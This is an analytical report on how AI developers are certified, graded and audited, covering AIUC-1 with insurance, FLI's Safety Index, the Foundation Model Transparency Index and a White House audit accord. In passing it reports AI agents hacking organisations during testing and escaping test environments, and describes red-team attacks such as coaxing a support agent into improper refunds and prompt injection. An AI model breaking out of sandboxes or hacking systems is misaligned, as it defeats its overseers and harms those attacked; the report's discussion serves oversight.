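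Raters also depend on developers to report these incidents. Anthropic found its own only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. TrustAtlas's earlier comparison listed two incidents for OpenAI and none for Anthropic, but a developer can have no listed incidents either because it is careful or because nobody has looked for them.

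A rater that cut a developer's score after every voluntary disclosure would give other developers a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents or keep quiet about them. The rater could instead take off more points for an incident the developer hid than for one it reported and fixed. To do that fairly, it would need a way to discover hidden incidents, such as access to test records or reports from staff.

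CSA plans to address part of this gap by adding controls on catastrophic risk to its AI Controls Matrix. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), CSA plans to develop ways of checking the new controls by the end of 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and publish companies' entries in the second half.

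## AIUC-1: a certifier that also sells insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, certifies AI agents under a standard it wrote, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for those that pass. It wants to face a financial penalty if an agent it certified later causes a loss, whereas a risk platform that gives a vendor a good score does not have to pay if the vendor's AI causes one. When the company launched in July 2025, co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

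Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire. Rajiv Dattani, another founder, had been an insurance partner at McKinsey and chief operating officer of the evaluation organisation METR. They started with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. The consultant Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, puts the total raised by September 2026 at $40 million.

### Fifty requirements in six areas

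AIUC-1 has just over 50 requirements. The examples below come from the recruiting newsletter Why You Should Join, which is favourable to AIUC, and from CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

| Area | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Safeguards against revealing personal data in answers |
| Security | Limits on automated probing of the agent |
| Safety | Blocks on topics outside the agent's job, such as medical advice |
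| Reliability | Outside tests for made-up answers at least every three months |
| Accountability | Logs of what the agent did |
| Society | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks |

Some requirements are mandatory and others optional, and AIUC revises the list every quarter. The standard is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires testers to attack the agent itself. Why You Should Join describes the requirements as pass or fail. But in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview with both founders on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kvist said that much of the standard concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks and each has to decide for itself. A buyer therefore needs to read the test results in the report as well as check for a certificate.

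The society requirements concern the public most directly, and they look like the weakest. In CompliancePoint's summary, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. Kvist told the podcast that societal harms caused the most controversy when AIUC drafted the standard, because a company buying an agent may not worry much about them. AIUC included the requirements partly because one bad incident could hurt the whole industry.

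### Who does each step

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with advice from security executives and researchers |
| Choose which agent to certify | The vendor |
| Find gaps and help close them | AIUC |
| Attack the agent in tests | AIUC |
| Approve audit firms | AIUC |
| Pick one of those firms | The vendor |
| Review policies and evidence, write the report | The audit firm |
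| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Repeat the technical tests every quarter | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC, with partner insurers |

The vendor pays a yearly fee of five to six figures, depending on how much the agent can do. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC approved, says an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba has provisional approval, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* includes only the audit of policies and operational controls.

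Suppose a shop's AI support agent can issue refunds. AIUC's testers might talk it into refunding an order that the shop's policy excludes. The vendor could then make the agent check the policy first and refer large refunds to a human, and AIUC would repeat the attack until it no longer worked. According to Kvist, as many as 25% of attacks of a certain kind sometimes succeed in the first round, and fixes often cut that rate by 90%. If those figures are typical, the process changes the products as well as the paperwork.

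The improvement may be smaller against real attackers, who don't repeat the attacks the vendor has just learned to block. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who had invested in AIUC, cited a study in which human attackers got past every defence they tried to beat. Kvist replied that the quarterly tests include new kinds of attack, and that how much testing is enough depends on what buyers want and will pay for.

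AIUC also helps vendors put safeguards in place before it tests them. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid a similar combination of advice and certification. Combining the two probably gets faults fixed sooner, but it means AIUC judges the results of its own advice.

A certificate lasts a year. Zeltser points out that it reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too.

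### ElevenLabs, from testing to a policy

ElevenLabs sells software for building voice agents that answer customers' calls. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, modelled on real failures such as made-up answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist.

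ElevenLabs' announcement describes the insurers only as "leading" and gives no limit, price or exclusions for the policy. It also leaves out how many of the tests the agents failed at first. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have had about 417. Even an agent that passed all 417 could have a true failure rate as high as 0.7% on tests of that kind, at the 95% confidence level.

More than three million voice agents run on ElevenLabs's platform, and customers built many of them for their own purposes. ElevenLabs tells customers that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to certification, and that one customer certified an agent for property enquiries in four weeks. So a hospital that builds an appointment line with ElevenLabs is not covered by ElevenLabs's certificate. However, Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the insurance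 can cover the actions of agents that customers deploy. The hospital would have to ask separately whether anyone has tested its own agent and whether the policy pays if that agent gives a patient the wrong time for an operation.

### Do frontier developers hold the certificate?

KPMG, which holds a certificate for an AI agent of its own, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. They sell agents for customer service, legal work and programming. Ada, another customer service company, also holds a certificate, as does Fieldguide, whose agents help audit firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). None of these companies is a frontier developer, and no known public record shows OpenAI, Anthropic or Google holding an AIUC-1 certificate. Besides Mann's investment and Kvist's old job, Anthropic is connected to AIUC through its deputy chief information security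 officer, who Dattani told the podcast was deeply involved in shaping the standard.

Small vendors have the most to gain. Dattani said this is because they lack the money to back large promises to customers themselves. Kvist added that they promise more. A company selling a support agent may claim that the agent will resolve a certain share of customers' requests, whereas a general chatbot comes with few specific promises.

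Both founders think the same approach could work for developers of the underlying models. A frontier developer could probably certify a coding agent under the current standard, since Kvist counts Claude Code as an agent. But the certificate would cover only that product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product". The agents that broke out of test environments in July 2026 were running in the developers' own tests, which a certificate for a product on sale would not have to cover.

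### Zeltser's and Korman's objections

With ISO/IEC 42001, different organisations write the standard, approve the certifiers and issue the certificates. AIUC does all three, and also runs the tests and sells the insurance. Zeltser calls the incentives this creates the most consequential question about AIUC-1, and reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees a conflict of interest at every step.

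AIUC's business could create several conflicts of interest. AIUC earns more if more vendors pass, so it has some reason to keep the requirements manageable. An audit firm that criticised AIUC's testing would be criticising the company that approves it. Each new certificate also creates a possible insurance customer.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. A bank with one agent that gives out branch opening hours and another that moves money could have only the first certified and advertise that certificate. The vendor also picks its auditor from AIUC's list, and the firms on the list compete for repeat business, as SOC 2 auditors do. Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuer-paid credit ratings.

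Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested the agent, provided the report names the agent, model versions, tools and data. Since 30 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance has listed certificates in its public registry, so buyers can at least check which of a vendor's products is certified.

AIUC answers that being lenient would lose it money because it also sells insurance. Kvist argued on the podcast that Moody's had nothing at stake in its ratings except trust, whereas AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Kvist prefers Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Manufacturers paid for its tests, as vendors pay AIUC, but the fire insurers that backed it also had to cover fire losses.

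### Does AIUC carry losses or earn commission?

Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, told the podcast that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay the claims. They also pay AIUC an amount that Dattani said would depend on their profit from the policies, so heavy losses would leave AIUC with little or nothing. AIUC preferred this arrangement to covering claims from its own balance sheet.

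Why You Should Join describes AIUC's insurance income somewhat differently, as mainly commission on customers' premiums, possibly with an extra payment if losses stay low. AIUC would then receive most of this income whether or not the agents were safe. AIUC has not published its contracts with insurers, so outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate. In both, claims can reduce AIUC's income, but AIUC does not pay any part of them.

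Whether AIUC's reply to its critics works depends on the size of that lost income. In a hypothetical case, a certifier would lose $80,000 in fees and commission by refusing a weak client. Certifying the client would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a $5 million claim, or $500,000 in expected claims.

| What a claim costs the certifier | Expected penalty for certifying | What it does |
|---|---|---|
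| A $20,000 bonus | $2,000 | Certifies |
| 20% of the claim, or $1 million | $100,000 | Refuses |

The certifier's decision changes when its share of the losses passes 16%, or $800,000 per claim. If Dattani's description is right, AIUC could lose that much without paying any claims, because one large loss might eliminate a year's income from an insurer. But this can only happen if the insurer pays AIUC at least $800,000 a year. The incentive is therefore weakest while AIUC has sold few policies, which is also when it most needs certified customers. And if losses have already reduced the year's income to nothing, one more weak client costs AIUC nothing further that year.

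Kvist also argued that the insurers would refuse to work with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. That could be a much bigger penalty than a lost bonus. In the example, the certifier would hesitate if a claim brought a 10% chance of losing business worth $8 million. Credit rating agencies relied on reputation in the same way, but insurers would notice the losses in their own accounts and could act quickly.

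None of these penalties applies to a vendor that has a certificate but no policy. Certified vendors are eligible for insurance but don't have to buy it, and Dattani expects some lower-risk products to need testing but not insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC's insurers receive no claim. A buyer persuaded by AIUC's argument therefore has reason to ask for the policy as well as the certificate.

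The insurers have the strongest reason to want strict tests, since they would bear the full $500,000 in the example. They could check AIUC's results by retesting a few certified agents themselves or hiring another laboratory to do it.

### What insurance cannot discipline

AIUC advertises cover for losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Neely describes AIUC's premise as the idea that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage, four times that limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays no more for a $5 billion accident than for a $50 million one. It still wants to prevent both, but it gains nothing from a precaution that would only make the larger one less severe.

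The harms listed in AIUC's coverage are mostly commercial: made-up answers, leaked data, copyright disputes, defamatory output and mistaken refunds or purchases. An insurer has no financial reason to care about a harm its policy excludes. Liability insurance also usually pays only if someone can hold the customer responsible. If criminals used a coding agent to break into a hospital, the hospital might never find out which agent they used.

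Other insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects this to create openings for specialist insurers. Trout became a research fellow at AIUC after doing the research, which AIUC did not fund.

Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, and for AI agents they have almost none. James Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, says agents also behave unpredictably and leave thin records, so even after a loss it can be hard to establish what happened. AIUC proposes to set terms using test results instead of past claims. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, and the tests are supposed to show how often an agent would cause one. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC says safer systems get better terms, which would reward vendors for doing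 more than the minimum.

The tests don't measure how often people will attack the agent. Suppose a shop's agent handles a million conversations a year and grants 2% of attempts to get an improper refund, at $300 each. If one conversation in 1,000 is such an attempt, the shop loses $6,000 a year. If one in ten is, because a trick has spread on social media, the shop loses $600,000, so the same test result could fit premiums a hundred times apart.

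That trick might also work on every agent that uses the same underlying model. Insurers can pay for house fires because most houses do not burn in the same week, but claims for AI agents could arrive together. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic and correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Its model is American nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance and the law limits their liability. Kvist also cites the nuclear scheme, puts the limit at about $15 billion, and sees it as a way to keep insurers inspecting plants even though they could not pay for the worst accident. AIUC hopes to move from risks of millions of dollars to tens of billions as insurers gain confidence.

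Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making insurance compulsory for developers. This would deal with uninsured companies but not with disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

### What the accountants add

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two fit together reasonably well, because SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls and AIUC-1 covers how its agent behaves. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

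The SOC 2 half is partly independent of AIUC, because the accountants who sign it answer to licensing authorities and peer reviewers that AIUC does not control. The AICPA also consults the public on its criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that it opened such a consultation in October. If the AICPA did the same for AIUC-1, outsiders could object to requirements that a vendor can meet with a document.

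But Schellman and Sensiba, two firms that audit against AIUC-1, also do SOC 2 work, so they already worked under accountants' rules. Vendors would still choose and pay their auditors. Peer reviewers read only the accountant's files, so they would not normally repeat the attacks on the agent to check AIUC's results, which are the main thing AIUC-1 adds to a SOC 2 report.

The AICPA may also be more reluctant to criticize AIUC because it has put its name to a product whose success depends partly on AIUC's reputation. The AICPA could offset this by having a laboratory with no stake in the insurance retest a random sample of certified agents, and by publishing how often the new results differ from the original ones.

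## Unpaid grades: the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two public indices grade AI developers without charging them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. Academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers cannot hire, dismiss or shop among these raters, so the indices help show how many of the problems with paid ratings are caused by the fee.

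### How nine developers got their grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

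FLI's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions, and five companies replied. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and, in their assigned domains, gave each company a letter grade. FLI let the experts decide how much each indicator mattered. It averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

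| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

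The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and FLI appears to round down. Anthropic fell 0.04 points short of the 2.7 needed for a B−, so no company got a grade above C+. OpenAI fell short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the index's text gives it that grade in one place. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic would have a B−, OpenAI would have a C+ and only Mistral would fail.

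Small changes since Winter 2025 are also hard to interpret, because FLI added an expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The larger changes are easier to explain. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the experts credited it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The experts found large gaps in its risk testing and criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

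### From Google's whistleblowing rules to a C−

One governance indicator rates the rules that protect employees who report safety problems. FLI's staff scored each company's rules from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the rules cover breaches of the company's safety framework.

Google has not published a whistleblowing policy. Its public code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and Google gave FLI more details in the company survey. FLI gave Google 10 for protecting people who report safety-framework breaches, 2 for how easy the policy is to find, and 0 on all five points about checking that the system works. Google's average was 5.6, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4, though both Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies. In the 2026 survey, Google replied that nothing had changed since the previous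 year and skipped the section, so its score seems to rest on old answers that FLI could not verify.

The experts saw this score alongside three other governance indicators: how much of the policy is public, how the company has treated people who spoke up, and whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Google's record included an AI engineer's claim that the company unfairly dismissed them for protesting against military work. Google disputes the claim. The experts gave Google a C− for governance and Anthropic a B, despite their almost identical scores for policy quality.

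Outsiders can trace the evidence behind the 5.6, but they cannot see how it became a C−. FLI keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed or which indicator lowered Google's grade most. If Google published a strong policy and its governance grade rose from a C− to a B−, its overall score would rise by only about 0.17, to 2.18, which is still a C.

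Meta's governance grade shows an advantage of letting experts use judgment. The company's rules scored a respectable 4.7, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An index based only on the company's own documents would not have included that enforcement.

### A hundred points for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower purpose. It measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper behind the first edition, states that the index aims to get developers to share more information.

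The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Readers can therefore see where each point came from, which they cannot do with FLI's grades.

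| Edition | Companies or groups scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Developers submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers submitted reports, researchers compiled six | 41 | 95 |

For the six companies that did not submit reports in 2025, the researchers searched by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on 8 that people had found. People still had to check its results because some of what it found was irrelevant. Agents like this could make unpaid ratings much cheaper to produce, but they can only use public information.

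The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives points for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. A developer that publishes alarming risk test results before release earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring results. A developer can sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. This is reasonable in a measure of transparency, but IBM's record score of 95 does not mean that its models are the safest.

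### What companies disclosed for an index

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) provides unusually direct evidence that a rating caused companies to disclose information. It asked developers to report on each of its 100 indicators, and their reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. Several companies, for instance, revealed how much computing power they had used in training. New information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

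The 2025 edition also led some companies to disclose information about a risk to the public. Earlier research had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. Wan and colleagues found this information for 8 of the 13 companies they assessed, and report that some of the 8 disclosed it because of the index.

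Some companies gave unflattering answers to FLI's survey. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Meta said it was developing a way for staff to report catastrophic risks, anonymously if they wished. FLI publishes the replies in full, so buyers and journalists can use them even if they disagree with the grades.

These examples concern what companies reported, and there is less evidence that public grades change how companies act. The best evidence Bommasani and colleagues describe comes from face recognition. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had gaps about as large as the other three had in 2017. The researchers did not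 choose the companies at random, but general progress in the technology probably doesn't explain the improvement, since it should have helped Amazon and Kairos too.

A company could improve its result in that audit only by changing how its product performed on the test, but it can gain most of the points in the transparency index by publishing a document.

### Why the scores fell in 2025

The average transparency score fell by 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the fall came from changes to the index. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and kept only 9 of the old ones unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they set stricter requirements for several indicators. Under the old rules, a developer could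 earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation".

The list of companies changed too. xAI and Midjourney, both new to the index, scored 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 46, still well below 58.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions used to train its 2024 model, but not its 2025 model. It had been one of the most eager participants, raising its score from 25 to 75 between the first two editions, but its score then fell to 66. Companies may not repeat a disclosure in the next edition, because nothing obliges them to.

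Participation also fell, from fourteen developers submitting reports in 2024 to seven in 2025, although the researchers had contacted more companies. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third was too busy. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which casts doubt on the second reason.

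The large developers' scores suggest that concern for reputation alone motivates a company only up to a point. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

### What freedom from fees buys

FLI failed three of the nine companies it graded and gave none a B, whereas the ISO/IEC 42001 certification audits that companies announce tend to report no problems. The fee explains only part of the difference. Companies apply for certificates when they expect to pass, and they can keep quiet if they fail. FLI grades companies that never asked to be graded. Four of the nine did not answer its survey, and they could not stop it from publishing their grades.

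Unpaid raters can also criticise the paid ones. FLI's 2026 survey asked companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside groups that test their models. The experts concluded that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence. An auditor that depends on the same developers for its income would find it harder to publish that conclusion.

An unpaid rater still depends on companies for information. The five companies that answered FLI's survey took the top five places. The seven companies that submitted reports to the transparency index in 2025 averaged about 54 points, and the six that did not averaged about 25. Well-run companies may be more willing to take part, but participants can also supply evidence that nobody else has.

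Safety is difficult to separate from openness in these grades. Eight companies appear in both indices, and they rank in a similar order, with a correlation of about 0.8. Open companies may also be safer, or the experts at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) may be able to give credit only for safety work they can see. In the second case, the safety index partly measures transparency, as ESG ratings do when they reward disclosure. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little. An accountant paid by a company could examine that protection if given access to the company's systems.

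### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute does not need to please the companies it grades, but it has its own positions. Its home page lists the index beside its campaigns and asks visitors to take action and donate. A group that warns the public about extreme risks may attract more support when companies get bad grades.

FLI's choice of domains also lowered the grades. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Without that domain, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9, a B−, and OpenAI would have risen to a C+, but the top four companies would have stayed in the same order.

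Two of the information-sharing indicators are harder to defend as measures of safety. One gives credit for answering FLI's own survey. The other covers support for an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A careful developer could still think the ban was bad policy. If the experts weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two together could change an overall score by at most 0.14, so including them affects the index's credibility more than its results.

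Academics who refuse fees from the companies they rate still have an interest in their future careers, and those companies can hire them. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the transparency index, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the latest edition came out. Wan and colleagues disclose this and report two sensible precautions: the team had finalised the scores beforehand, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's work.

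### Objections to the grades

Companies often argue that publishing security measures would help attackers. Wan and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off but think companies can meet their indicator on protecting model weights with little or no loss of security. They point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both met this indicator.

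Another criticism is that an average can hide a serious problem. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that Anthropic came first in the safety index while facing questions about whether the American military had used its AI in an attack on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. FLI added a military indicator for this edition, and the experts criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". Anthropic still received the best grade of the nine for current harms, a B−, because that domain also covers subjects such as benchmark results and user privacy.

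One of FLI's experts called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment". FLI agrees that the domain probably understates the harm, because benchmarks do not capture effects such as self-harm linked to chatbots, and it plans to broaden the domain.

### Do buyers use the grades?

No known contract, purchasing policy or survey of buyers shows a customer choosing or rejecting a developer because of either index. The grades do get press coverage. For example, Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) carried a news agency's report on the Summer results. Lawmakers have also used the transparency index, according to Wan and colleagues, who say its first edition contributed to the EU AI Act's disclosure rules and a bill in the US Congress.

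*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWeek, recommends the safety index to buyers and calls it more useful as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves than as a ranking of products. The article advises purchasing teams to ask for current test results, plans for handling incidents and an explanation of any change to a developer's safety commitments. A vendor risk platform might not prompt buyers to ask about such changes. FLI's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

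The grades would work less well as a purchasing threshold. A hospital group that required at least a B would have had no developer to buy from, and one that required at least a C could have chosen only Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The grades also go out of date quickly. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Summer edition in June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the agent escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

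The experts did notice a related weakness. In their comments, they warned that companies were doing too little to examine the risks of using models internally, and that outside testing of OpenAI's models had finished only after a period of broad internal use. A buyer who looked only at the grades would have missed this and seen that OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and higher than every other company graded.

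## Auditors hired by AI developers: the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

People who grade developers for free can use only what a developer publishes or agrees to tell them. An auditor working inside the company can have access to more, including test records, unreleased models and the staff who work on them. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits of the largest developers. Under both plans, each developer would choose its own auditor.

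### Four layers of controls

President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell AI models, did not sign. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase that appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It asks each company for four layers of controls:

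1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

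The accord covers more than the documents developers usually show their customers, such as a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate, do. Because it includes training, it should cover failures like those of July 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. Those documents could omit such failures.

The external audit still has the main weakness of a SOC 2 report, which is that the company designs the controls. If a company decides to review its agents' outside connections once a day and does so, that control works as intended, even though an agent could break into another system and finish within an hour. A good auditor would criticise the design, but one that only confirmed the daily review would have satisfied the accord.

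Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh because the accord brings in outsiders, although each company appoints its own.

### A deadline for hiring but not for finishing

The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

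The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards. They might use that time to learn how a company operates. They might also help write the standards, in which case they would later be auditing their own advice.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The Reuters report does not name any company's auditor.

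The accord also doesn't define independence or say who qualifies as an "auditor or evaluator". The term could cover an accounting firm with no experience of testing models, or a laboratory that has never examined a company's management. The four layers provide for reports to the board, but not to buyers, the government or the public. If the reports stay private, a company could hire two auditors and mention only the one that was satisfied.

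### Two audit firms ask for rules

In November, executives of two firms that sell such audits asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments that differ greatly in rigour. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards and restrict the assessment to a narrow scope. Customers might then read a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

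Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds the commercial argument that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less work.

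Both firms would benefit from the rules they want. Qualification requirements could shut out cheap competitors, and possibly nonprofit evaluators that know a lot about AI but have no accreditation. Desai also praises the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering, and Schellman does both audits. Fortune, which published the article, discloses that Schellman sells the services discussed in it.

Their complaint about price is still reasonable. The firms in Delve's network allegedly offered audits for less than careful work would cost, and buyers had trouble telling these audits from careful ones. But a developer could follow all of Desai's rules and still choose and pay its assessor, as Schellman's clients do.

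### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, set out a more demanding model in January 2026, before the accord. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, published the paper. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

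Each step up requires more access. For a short audit, a developer might provide selected documents and let the auditors test one model. Auditors who want to rule out deception need to compare what managers tell them with records and systems that the managers did not select. For instance, someone auditing the daily review of outside connections would want the original logs as well as the company's summary.

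The accord does not require audits to reach a particular AAL. An audit at AAL-1 would satisfy it, and so might a document review that fell short of AAL-1. If the six companies stated which level their auditors had reached, buyers could compare the audits.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues favour disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also discuss replacing direct payment with options such as the levies and regulator-run funds mentioned earlier. Waiting periods keep some of the best-qualified people out of audits for a time, which is a drawback in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists.

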